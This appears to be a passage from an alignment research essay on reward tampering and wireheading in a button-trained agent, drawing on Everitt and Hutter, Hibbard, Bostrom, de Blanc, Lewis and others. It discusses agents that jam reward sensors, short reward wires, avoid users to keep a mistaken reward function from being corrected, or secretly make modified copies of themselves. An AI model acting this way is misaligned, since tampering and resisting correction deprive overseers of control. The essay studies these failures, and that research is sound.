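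Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* is meant to avoid this problem while keeping the convenience of a reward button. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function rather than as the thing to maximise. Without further restrictions, however, it still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent lost on purpose and jammed its reward sensor at 1, it would have both a lost game and apparently conclusive evidence that losing is worth +1. It predicts this, so it values the plan at 1, above the neutral position.

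Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. For each action, the agent predicts both the reward it will receive, given what it knows about its sensors, and the reward it *ought* to receive, given its present beliefs about what is valuable. An action is permissible only if these predictions agree in every state it might lead to. With the sensor jammed, the agent is certain that it will receive a 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that the lost game deserves one, so the plan is not permissible. If it loses without touching the sensor, the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position, so it goes on trying not to lose.

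The restriction is a version of what Armstrong calls the conservation of expected ethics. The agent can learn from the evidence it receives, but must not choose an action because of which way it will shift the evidence. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether it contains milk, though seeing a carton should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door is equivalent to jamming the sensor.

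They also tried the scheme on a toy problem with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four settings of the reward sensor. The ordinary agent always went to a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most choices of parameters, the restricted agent was permitted only states with an accurate sensor.

This differs from Byrnes's claim in why the agent abstains. His agent refuses the short circuit because it gives that option a low score. Everitt and Hutter say a permanent reward of 1 would be ideal for their chess player, which abstains only because its designers have taken that option away. Their proof also doesn't cover everything a designer would want. It deals with a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires that the two predictions agree in every state where the sensor is working normally and that at least one permissible action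 exists. To show that the agent learns the right values, they also assume that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The agent could still delude itself by accident, or somebody else could delude it.

Everitt and Hutter concede in an appendix that some utility functions may directly assign high utility to self-delusion. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a function of the world can give a high score to a jammed sensor. An agent with such a function would judge the world, as Hibbard recommends, and still jam the sensor.

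### Judging tomorrow by today's rule

A simpler remedy comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent simulate its future and score it with its current reward function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this *current-reward-function optimisation* and work out what it needs to succeed.

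Let S be the state of the world at a future time t, and let R_t be the reward function installed at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k adds up R_t(S), so it can gain by changing R_t. The modified agent instead adds up R_k(S), using the function installed when it makes the plan. Suppose someone presses the red button once a day, each press earns a reward of 1, and the agent is planning ten days ahead. It could change the code tonight so that the function returns 1 every second. The ordinary agent gives this plan a score of 864,000. The modified agent gives it at most 10, the same score as leaving the code alone, and less if the change would lead people to press the button less often.

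This leaves open how the agent should treat its own later choices, which would change under a new reward function. Everitt and colleagues compare the possibilities in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct it if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares.

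The ordinary agent sets the function to reward both and collects everything. An agent that uses its current function, and takes into account how a correction would change its later behaviour, steers clear of the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that uses its current function but plans as if a correction would make no difference to its later behaviour neither tampers nor avoids the user. It walks past, gets the correction and collects diamonds as intended. The rock collector is the one that resembles Byrnes's agent guarding its wire. Neither tampers in order to get a bigger number, but a mistaken value gets the same protection from them as a good one. (Hibbard also has a proof that, under common assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions.)

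The guarantee that the rock collector has no motive to influence its reward function, except to preserve it, rests on three assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues say may not fully hold in many contexts. First, the reward function must be private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate. Second, the function must carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might edit it to see how the user reacts. Third, the rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed at the time. The second assumption is unnecessary for the diamond collector.

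That last assumption fits poorly with an agent that values presses of a wired-up button, because part of what this agent values is a fact about its own reward machinery. The assumption can hold if a designer treats the wire as an ordinary part of the world, but it fails if the wire belongs to the installed reward function. The agent would still have reasons to keep the wire intact, but these would come from its values, not from the general result.

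Current-reward-function optimisation also doesn't stop the agent from faking a press with the photograph. If the current reward function takes its input from the camera, it gives a faked press the same reward of 1 as a real one. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the reward function's input. They favour Hibbard's remedy, in which the function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of its raw observations.

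This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in a press as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the first number will then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop its world model from changing, or to make sure the reward function changes with it. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is complete, or the beliefs won't contain the information the function needs.

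Everitt and colleagues leave aside the case where a reward function favours the wrong thing from the start. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function would still gain by seizing the button if that function counts real presses.

### What in the model is the button?

Because these designs have the agent judge the world by its own model, they all shift the difficulty to determining which part of the model matters. Hibbard imagines the designer supplying a specification, perhaps a description or a set of pictures, for the agent to match to a structure in the model it learns. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. He assumes that suitable matching methods exist and doesn't discuss how they would work. He says that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or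 keeps searching, and notes when discussing his miniature world that it could also match several things. Everitt and Hutter add that if the agent's internal states are opaque to its designers, as they are in a neural network, a good utility function may be very hard to specify.

The match also depends on the accuracy of the model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard thinks agents with models that bad will come to harm in much simpler ways than wireheading.

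Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof that covers a broad class of agents. His examples show that an agent can learn about a world, have the means to fake its observations, and choose not to. This refutes the idea that every sufficiently clever maximiser must end up in the delusion box. The examples are less informative about an agent trained with a red button, because nobody has written a specification for it. A few presses have to serve as the specification, and each coincided with a hand on the wall, an image in the camera and a current in the wire, so the presses alone don't determine which of these the agent should value.

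## The video, the spare button and the wire: which thing the agent values

The reader who argued with Byrnes in 2025 had also noticed this problem, and thought that greater intelligence would make it worse. The reader wrote that a very dull agent will enjoy videos of somebody pressing the button, because it can't tell them from the real thing. A slightly smarter agent will care about the actual button. But if its designers overshoot even slightly, the agent will realise that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. The reader could see no reason why the agent's concern should stop at the button.

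People do seem to stop at a sensible level of "realness". The reader again credited evolution, since much of the learning happened before any of us were born. Designers might likewise have to do some of the learning outside the agent and build in the right level.

### Why the agent gives up on videos

Byrnes replied to the point about videos that his agent never stops learning. If it watches a video of a press, no reward follows, and it decides that the video isn't the real thing. He compared the agent to a woman who has always liked jazz but is now clinically depressed. She puts some on, finds she doesn't enjoy it, turns it off and probably won't bother next time.

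Suppose every press the agent has seen was real. The image of a press and the press itself have always occurred together, so a learner that splits the credit evenly gives each a value of 0.5. Then the agent watches some videos of presses. The image now appears without a reward, and its value falls. The next real press brings more reward than the agent expected, which raises the value of the press. If the agent keeps seeing both videos and real presses, the value of the image ends at 0 and the value of the real press at 1.

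Byrnes argues more generally in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that a resemblance between situations helps only until the learner picks up on the differences. For example, an animal's innate reward function might punish it for seeing a big spider. Knowing that a spider is nearby but out of sight resembles seeing one, so at first the animal may avoid that situation too. But no punishment comes while the spider is out of sight, so the animal learns that the situation is fine. It could even make itself feel better by closing its eyes.

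This supports his claim about videos, but it doesn't help with the wire. A short circuit looks much less like a press than a good video does, yet it would bring a reward. Experience can explain why an agent comes to value pressing the button rather than watching the video, but something else has to stop it from going on to value the short circuit instead.

### Knowing about the wire and wanting the current

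Making the agent a little smarter, as the reader imagined, could mean giving it more knowledge or updating its desires further. Byrnes treats these as separate kinds of learning in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). His agent already understands buttons thoroughly, so it already has the knowledge the reader imagined adding.

Updating the agent's desires further, however, pulls it towards whatever brings reward. Never trying the short circuit protects the agent only if it doesn't already want the current, and it may have learned to want the current from ordinary presses.

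### One history, two agents

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the agent has experienced button presses with the wire connected and with it disconnected. A press sends current to the learning process and earns a reward of 1 if the wire is connected, and earns 0 otherwise. The agent has never experienced current without a press. It describes each event by three features, each either present (1) or absent (0).

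| Event | Press | Current | Press with current | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired press | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unwired press | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse from a short circuit | 0 | 1 | 0 | never tried |

The value of an event is the sum of the weights on the features present, where a is the weight on the press, b on the current and c on the two together. The unwired presses require a = 0, and the wired presses require a + b + c = 1, so b + c = 1. Any split between b and c that meets this condition fits the agent's history perfectly. If b = 1, the agent values current, and if c = 1, it values a press that comes with current.

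The split the agent reaches depends on how it learns. A linear learner might start with every weight at 0 and, after each event, shift the weights of the features present by a fifth of the prediction error. The first wired press moves all three weights to 0.2. An unwired press then lowers the weight on the press to 0.16 and leaves the others unchanged. Current and press-with-current have always occurred together, so their weights stay equal. With enough presses of both kinds, the weight on the press settles at 0 and the other two settle at 0.5 each.

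Given a choice between ten pulses from a short circuit and three real presses, this agent scores the pulses at 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the presses at 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3, so it shorts the wire. An agent with all the weight on press-with-current scores the pulses at 0 and the presses at 3, so it chooses the presses. Both agents predict every past reward correctly, and neither is mistaken about the wiring.

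The short circuit has the higher total value in this comparison whenever b is above 0.3. If the choice is between ten presses a day and a pulse every second, b only has to exceed 10/86,400, or about 0.00012. An agent that adds up values in this way will refuse the short circuit only if it has assigned almost no credit to the current.

Byrnes has two ways to resist this. He expects credit to go to what the agent notices just before the reward, and it sees the button but not the current. Suppose the thought of current is only a tenth as active as the other features during a press. The same learner then ends with about 0.099 on current and 0.990 on press-with-current. If the agent later pictures the short circuit vividly, ten pulses score 0.99 and lose to three presses. (A full day of pulses would still score about 8,554 and beat ten presses easily.)

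He can also deny that the agent adds up pulses. In his candy-store example, a plan appeals to a person because of the thoughts it brings to mind, and 86,400 pulses need not seem 86,400 times as attractive as one. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the refusal depend on exactly how the agent scores large quantities.

### What the agent notices first

The order in which the linear learner acquires its features affects what it values. Suppose that at first it has no separate feature for current, only one for a press and one for a press of a working button. Training gives the press a weight of 0 and the working press a weight of 1. When the agent later gains a feature for current, that feature's weight starts at 0. The agent already predicts the reward for a working press exactly, so there is no prediction error to give current any weight, and ten pulses score 0.

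Reversing the order reverses the result. If the agent thinks about presses and current first, current gets the whole weight of 1. The agent thinks of a press with current too late for that idea to get any weight, and ten pulses score 10.

Psychologists call this *blocking*, which Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. An animal first learns that a light predicts food, and then receives food after the light and a tone together. When it later hears the tone alone, it may not respond, because the light already predicted the food and the tone added no information. But Maes and colleagues, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), reported fifteen failed attempts to reproduce the effect, although Soto argued in 2018 that their choice of stimuli could explain the failures.

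Blocking would protect an agent that learned to love the button before it knew about wires. Byrnes can't rely on this, because he assumes that his agent understands buttons from the start, and his training recipe gives it general knowledge of the world before the first press. That knowledge makes the agent's attitude well informed, but it also allows the current in the wire to get credit for the reward. Byrnes therefore has to rely on the agent not thinking about the current while somebody presses the button.

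### Spare buttons, new buttons and copies

Even an agent that cares only about presses has to decide which presses count. The table compares three values that fit the same training history.

| Event | Reward to the agent | Values this particular button while wired | Values any button wired to its own reward | Values current in its reward wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press of the original button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
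| Press of a spare button wired to a lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press of a copy's button, wired to the copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press of a new button wired to the agent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short circuit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The spare button is the easy case. In the comments on *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an agent that comes to want other red buttons pressed. When somebody presses them and no reward arrives, the agent is disappointed and loses interest in them.

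The three values differ only over events that would bring a reward. If the agent tries a new button that somebody has wired to it, it learns from the reward that new buttons count. An agent that wants to keep valuing only the original button therefore has to avoid new buttons as well as the short circuit.

The line between a new button and a short circuit isn't obvious. A button is a device for bringing two pieces of metal together. If its plastic cap is removed, a person can press the contacts together with a finger. If the housing is removed as well, the person is pinching two bare wires. An agent that values presses needs some view about which of these still counts as a press, and a few presses of an ordinary button won't have taught it that.

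If the agent copies itself and the copy's learning process is connected to a second button, the copy will at first still value the original button, even though that button no longer rewards it. After enough presses of both buttons, it will come to prefer its own. Byrnes suggests that an agent might secretly make modified copies of itself to gather resources and eventually help press the button. This plan could fail if the copies kept learning and had their own buttons, so the agent would have reason to change how they learn.

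### Bostrom's lump of Play-Doh and his secret numbers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI whose designers directly give it the final goal that an inert red button stay unpressed, so there is no wire to tempt it. In the passage that *Reward button alignment* reprints, he adds that the AI needn't ever be able to find out whether anyone has pressed the button. It only has to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves its principal than if it rebels.

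This AI wants the opposite outcome from Byrnes's agent, and it also got its value in a different way. An agent could never learn from reward to value pressing an inert button. In the example above, unwired presses drove the weight on the press to 0, and pressing Play-Doh would do the same. Byrnes needs a working wire to train his agent, so he can't avoid the question of the wire by removing it.

Bostrom's other suggestion was to make what the AI values hard to counterfeit. The AI would place final value on receiving *cryptographic reward tokens*, secret sequences of numbers that its makers generate before they build it. They would build the matching ciphers into its motivation system and store the numbers securely, ready to destroy them quickly if the AI tried to seize them. The AI couldn't produce these numbers by short-circuiting its reward signal, as it could a stream of 1s.

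He also proposed making the next token worth much more than all the later ones combined. The first might give the AI 99% of its maximum utility, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token. Even if the AI were sure of getting every token after that, rebelling would be worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802. If the AI has a 99% chance of getting each of the next two tokens by cooperating, then cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.9899. The AI therefore does better to cooperate, provided it trusts its operators to deliver the tokens.

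Byrnes thinks the passage is dated, since researchers now rarely talk about simply giving an AI a final goal. He believes the central idea of the tokens could still work with reward training, perhaps with several people holding the keys, but he considers it only slightly better than a button on a wall. Training would also bring back the ambiguity about what the agent values, because some part of the machine has to check each number and issue a reward. An agent that has only ever seen valid tokens followed by rewards could come to value either the tokens or the output of the check.

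### When the agent's picture of the world changes

So far the agent has kept all its concepts and at most added one. A larger change to its world model could remove the concept that its value depends on. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the model in which it describes its environment, and a goal that refers to things in an old model may have no clear meaning in a new one.

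His example is an agent that understands the world through classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Then it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It has to translate its goal into the terms of the new model before it can plan how to achieve it.

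De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the agent can score the new state by averaging the old utility function U over that distribution. To find φ, he also looks for a second map from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that best reproduces each model's predictions using the other, both about what the agent will see and about how its actions will change things.

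He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs of a computer search matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would expect.

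The button is less straightforward. Suppose an agent's old model has only two states, pressed and not pressed. Its camera reports the state correctly 99% of the time and its reward signal 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It then learns about short circuits, which produce a reward of 1 without a picture of a press. In the old model, the chance of that combination is 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01, if somebody has pressed the button, and 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, if nobody has. Judged by what the agent observes, a short circuit looks more like a press. Swap the reliability of the camera and the signal, and it looks more like no press. (The full method also compares how the states change, which could alter the answer.)

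De Blanc presents his method as ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of models, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large ones. He notes that an agent can avoid these crises if its goal refers only to its inputs, as AIXI's does, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change. He finds this unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

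Byrnes's agent already knows about wires, so discovering one would not cause a crisis. But *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* counts such crises among the downsides of protecting an agent's values from further learning. If the values keep updating, the agent is drawn towards the short circuit. If they stop, its desires depend more on the order of its early experiences, and no reward will correct it when it stretches an old concept to cover something new. Byrnes calls the choice "pick your poison" and has no elegant solution.

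He does see a possible compromise in human compassion. On his account, the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates only when simple innate cues indicate that a person is really there, but still responds at other times to the thought of somebody far away. A designer could similarly let the agent's values change only while a hand is on the button. A mouse could then chew through the insulation without getting the agent hooked. But the current would keep any value it had acquired during real presses, and with the even split from the earlier example, the agent would still short the wire for ten pulses.

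An agent whose values had stopped changing would face the opposite problem. If its owner replaced the copper wire with a radio link, the agent would have only its old concept to help it decide whether a button with no wire was still the thing it valued.

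## The shopping list and the queue: beliefs about what is and judgements about what ought to be

Suppose training has left the agent with a clear idea of which presses count, and it regards pressing its wired-up button as the best thing in the world. Byrnes says this is not a false belief, because it is an "ought" and not an "is". The distinction goes back to David Hume, who noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality described how things are and then, without explanation, began saying how things ought to be. Hume could not see how the second kind of statement could follow from the first.

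The agent knows that a wire runs behind the wall, that every reward so far has followed a press, and that a short circuit would bring more reward than the presses do. These facts alone don't imply anything about what is best. The agent could draw a conclusion by adding the premise that whatever brings the most reward is best, but that premise is already a judgement about what ought to be.

A critic who tells the agent to care about the reward number instead of button presses is therefore making a recommendation, which the agent can reject without misunderstanding its training. The agent has no stronger case for persuading the critic, since the way the button is wired doesn't establish that pressing it is best.

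### The shopper and the detective

Hume also denies that a desire has "any representative quality" (quoted in Sobel and Copp, 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). A belief is a sort of copy of the world and can be inaccurate, but a desire can't be false because it isn't a copy of anything.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine. He can't fix this by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, though, he should change the word. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire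 moves people to change the world to fit the desire.

Michael Smith, in a 1987 defence of Hume's theory of motivation, explained the difference between beliefs and desires by what each tends to do. Roughly, when the agent sees that nobody is pressing the button, the belief that somebody is pressing it tends to disappear, while the desire for somebody to press it tends to remain and disposes the agent to get it pressed. Byrnes's agent writes an app, so by this test it has a desire.

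Sobel and Copp reject direction-of-fit accounts, and the learned value function is a hard case for such accounts because it has both directions of fit at different times. While the agent is learning, the function works like the detective's record: if a reward differs from the estimate, the learning rule changes the estimate. While the agent is planning, the function works like the shopping list, and the agent changes the world to get what the function scores highly.

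A critic could use this to argue that the agent is mistaken. In the earlier worked example, the agent gave the short circuit a score of 0, although it would have brought a reward of 10. As a forecast of reward, 0 is wrong. But the agent already has the correct forecast of 10 in its world model, and it uses the value function to choose between plans. Similarly, if the shopper borrowed the detective's notebook and used it to buy the same things next week, the notebook would be serving as a shopping list, even though the detective wrote it as a record.

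### The man in the queue

Byrnes illustrates the gap between facts and motives in the "Era of Experience" post. He imagines that you see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. You learn that Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes, that nobody minds his being there, that you could join the queue, and what would happen if you did. These are all facts about what is, and they will make you want to join only if you already like ice cream.

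Learning what Ahmed wants doesn't change this. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking without coming to share their aims. Most people do pick up a little "ought" from watching others, particularly people they admire. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which give people a motive to fit in for its own sake. If you see someone take up skateboarding, you are more likely to try it if you admire them and less likely if you despise them, even though the observed fact is much the same in both cases.

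Byrnes devised the example to explain how an AI without such drives could understand people perfectly and not care about them, but it also applies to the wire. When the agent works out that connecting two wires would deliver a stream of 1s, it learns where that queue leads, but it has a reason to connect them only if it already wants the 1s.

A reader asked the philosopher Thomas Pogge a similar question, whether believing that an action gives pleasure must motivate a person to do it. Pogge (2007) answered that, on the Humean view, the belief can motivate you only if you desire the pleasure or desire to avoid it. Sinhababu generalizes this in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, arguing that reasoning can change a desire only if one of its premises is a desire.

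The principle is about reasoning, so it allows that *experiencing* a short circuit might change what the agent wants. It rules out the route that Byrnes's reader had in mind, in which a slightly cleverer agent comes to care about the current instead of the button just by thinking about the wire. But if the agent had already learned to value current a little, thinking about the wire could activate that desire without violating the principle.

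### What "the press is best" could mean

Byrnes says that the agent can "think" that pressing the button is the best thing in the world. "Think" here could mean a desire, a belief about what is good, or a belief about the agent's own values. On Hume's view, a desire can't be false. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief about what is good can be. A belief about the agent's own values can be false on any view.

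If the agent's view that pressing the button is best is a desire, and Hume is right about desires, no fact can refute it, though facts can change what the agent does to satisfy it. Suppose a cleaner secretly unplugs the wire. The agent keeps writing apps in return for presses that are no longer the kind it wants. When it discovers that the button is disconnected, it gives up its false belief about the wire and goes to look for the plug, but its desire for presses of a wired-up button does not change.

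If the agent believes that presses are good, whether it is mistaken depends largely on whether there are facts about goodness. Moral realists think there are, and that these facts don't depend on anyone's opinion. A realist might say that what matters is whether conscious beings flourish, so a button press is worth nothing in itself and the agent is wrong. Calling the agent's judgement an "ought" doesn't answer this objection, because realists think an "ought" can be false. Some other philosophers think all such beliefs are false because nothing is good, and others think that talk of goodness expresses attitudes rather than beliefs.

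If the claim that pressing the button is best is a belief about what the agent values, it can be false whatever we think about morality. The previous section described a learner that had assigned half the value of a wired press to the current. That agent could sincerely report that it cared only about presses, then break open the wall when somebody offered it ten pulses. It would have been wrong about what it valued, as people are sometimes wrong about how much they want to move to the country.

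| What the agent learns | Desire for wired presses | Belief that wired presses are good | Belief that wired presses are all it values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button is disconnected | Stays, and the agent wants to reconnect it | Stays | Stays |
| A short circuit would bring a reward of 10 | Stays | Stays, unless the agent thinks reward is what makes things good | Stays |
| Half the value of a press comes from the current | Stays, alongside a desire for current | Stays | Refuted |
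| Presses are worthless, if there is such a fact | May stay, against the agent's own judgement | Refuted | Stays |

Byrnes's remark makes most sense as a claim about a desire, because he describes a learned value function that ranks plans. An agent built this way needn't have any opinion about what is good in the realist's sense. But if desires are a kind of belief, a realist could still call the agent's desire false.

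### Lewis's test

David Lewis set out to refute a theory of that sort. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, a paper first published in 1988, describes a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You grit your teeth and vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good. It looks as though a belief has overruled your desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate is a cold one. (A desire for button presses could be as cold as this and still govern everything the agent does.)

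His opponent can insist that the belief about goodness did the work. Lewis turned this into a precise claim, *Desire as Belief*: a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Let A be the proposition that somebody presses the button today, and let G be the proposition that A is good. D(A) is the strength of the agent's desire for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) is the probability it gives to G. Then

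D(A) = P(G)

Lewis added a requirement that critics call *Invariance*. Learning that A is true should not change how much the agent desires A. It might be pleased to hear about the press, but the news by itself doesn't make a press a better or worse thing to have happened. Once the agent has learned A, the probability it gives to G is P(G | A), the probability of G given A. If Desire as Belief holds before and after the news, and the desire stays the same, then

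P(G | A) = P(G)

So the agent must treat whether a press will happen as irrelevant to whether a press would be good. It could start out that way, but other news can make one relevant to the other. Suppose the agent gives A and G a probability of 0.5 each and regards them as independent. Then a reliable source reports that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Before the report | After the report |
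|---|---|---|
| Somebody presses the button, and a press is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Somebody presses the button, and a press is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Nobody presses the button, but a press would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Nobody presses the button, and a press would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |

The report eliminates the last possibility, and the other three share its probability equally. P(G) is now 0.67, the sum of the first and third rows. But G is true in only one of the two rows in which somebody presses the button, so P(G | A) is still 0.5. According to Desire as Belief, the agent now desires the press to degree 0.67 but would desire it only to degree 0.5 on learning that it had happened, which violates Invariance.

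A theory of rational desire should hold even when an agent receives a report as odd as this one. Lewis's original proof reached a similar result through a longer argument, and he gave simpler arguments of this kind in a 1996 sequel. He concluded that, trivial cases aside, Desire as Belief contradicts the standard theory of rational choice.

### Replies to Lewis

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the strength of the desire should match P(G | A), the probability that a press is good supposing that it happens. In the example this probability is 0.5 before the report, after it, and once the agent learns of the press, so there is no conflict. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested other responses in 1997, such as adopting a decision theory based on what an action would cause instead of what it would be evidence for, or saying that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents.

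In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) exploit the fact that Lewis keeps the proposition "A is good" fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the proposition can change too. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, because for any strength of desire between 0 and 1, a critic can usually find *some* proposition with the same probability, even one unrelated to objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several respectable ethical theories do make "good" or "right" depend on the agent in this way. For the button agent, "good" might mean "good by my present values". Its judgement would then be close to a belief about itself, which a realist could not refute by pointing out that presses are objectively worthless.

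Bradley and List (2009) give the reply most relevant to the wire in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. They describe each possible world by two lists, one of ordinary facts and one of evaluative facts, and consider an agent that treats the two as independent. The probability of each world is then the probability of its ordinary facts multiplied by the probability of its evaluative facts. If the agent learns that the wire is copper, or that somebody has pressed the button, P(G) stays at 0.5. Desire as Belief and Invariance both hold, however many ordinary facts the agent learns. The earlier problem arose when the agent learned "A or G", which mixes the two kinds of fact.

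An agent like this respects Hume's gap in its probabilities as well as its logic, since no information about the wiring changes its opinion of what is good. But a belief about goodness fixes its desire to press the button, and a realist may consider that belief false. Hume's gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's attitude can't be mistaken.

Ordinary facts can also be evidence about goodness. If a wise and kind owner presses the button only when a press would be good, learning of a press should raise P(G). Bradley and List think that we should drop Invariance in such cases, because learning A unsurprisingly changes the agent's opinion of A. They compare the agent to a poor sprinter who is good at the high jump, and so hopes that the high jump counts for more in judging an athlete. If she learned that she was going to sprint well after all, she might hope that sprinting counts for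 more. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is implausible.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that Invariance contradicts Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A can be understood as how welcome the news of A would be. It is never news that A is either true or false, so the value of learning this has to stay constant, and by convention it is 0. Suppose a press is worth one unit more to the agent than no press. At even odds, the news of a press is worth +0.5 and the news of no press −0.5, which average to 0. If the agent becomes 90% sure of a press, the values must become +0.1 and −0.9, because 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. As the agent approaches certainty of a press, the value of that news approaches 0, whereas Invariance requires it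 to stay the same.

Dropping Invariance doesn't rescue the simple version of Desire as Belief. Stefánsson and Bradley give separate arguments against any version with only two levels of goodness. They prefer Broome's idea, in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that pressing the button has a goodness of 10 and a 70% chance that it has none, it should desire pressing it to degree 3. Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this idea. Stefánsson and Bradley find it consistent with Jeffrey's theory, provided that the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

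Lewis's proof therefore helps Byrnes less than it first seems to. It would have shown that a rational agent's desires can't simply match its beliefs about what is good, but realists have enough ways to avoid that conclusion that they can still defend a close connection. Stefánsson and Bradley also stress, however, that the connection is a requirement of rationality and doesn't make desires and beliefs the same state. In Byrnes's agent, desires can change without beliefs, since an accidental short circuit raises the learned value function whether or not the agent has changed its mind about anything. A realist can say that such an agent ought to desire only what is good, but would need a further argument to show that its existing desire is a false belief.

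### Reward as evidence about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, have proposed a way for facts about reward to bear on values. On their account, people's brains model the world as though it contained "my values" and try to learn about them from evidence, mainly reward. The agent is then estimating a hidden quantity, and can improve its estimate, rather than simply wanting the press or consulting a moral truth.

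Wentworth gives the example of escamoles, a dish of edible ant larvae. If someone knows that they recoil automatically from all insects, their disgust at escamoles gives them little evidence about whether they value eating the dish, because they would have felt disgusted either way. When a known cause accounts for the evidence, the evidence gives less support to other possible causes. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

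As an invented example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it values some new activity. It expects a reward with probability 0.9 if it values the activity and 0.1 if it doesn't. It tries the activity and receives a reward. The two explanations now have equal weight, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the probability that it values the activity rises to 50%. Now suppose the activity is shorting the wire. The agent knows that the reward will arrive whatever its values are, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

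An agent that reasoned as Wentworth and Lorell describe could turn down the short circuit for a different reason from Byrnes's agent, and it would be less vulnerable to accidents. If a mouse shorts the wire, Byrnes's agent can come to like short circuits, but this agent would discount the reward if it knew about the mouse. Everitt and Hutter's chess player also treats reward as evidence, but it needs its designers to forbid the jammed sensor. Wentworth and Lorell's agent would have less need of such a ban because it understands what caused the reward.

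The same reasoning applies to the press. With the wire intact, a press sends a 1 to the learning process whatever the agent's values are. An agent that knows this can explain away every reward from the button, so its confidence that it values presses never changes. To treat the press as evidence and the short circuit as interference, it needs a prior view about which causes of reward reveal its values.

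A commenter raised a human version of this problem with Wentworth. Suppose you love singing, but it feels meaningless while you are ill. You could say that the illness is interfering with your reward system, or that what you value is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit everything you have felt, and the commenter saw no principled way to choose between them.

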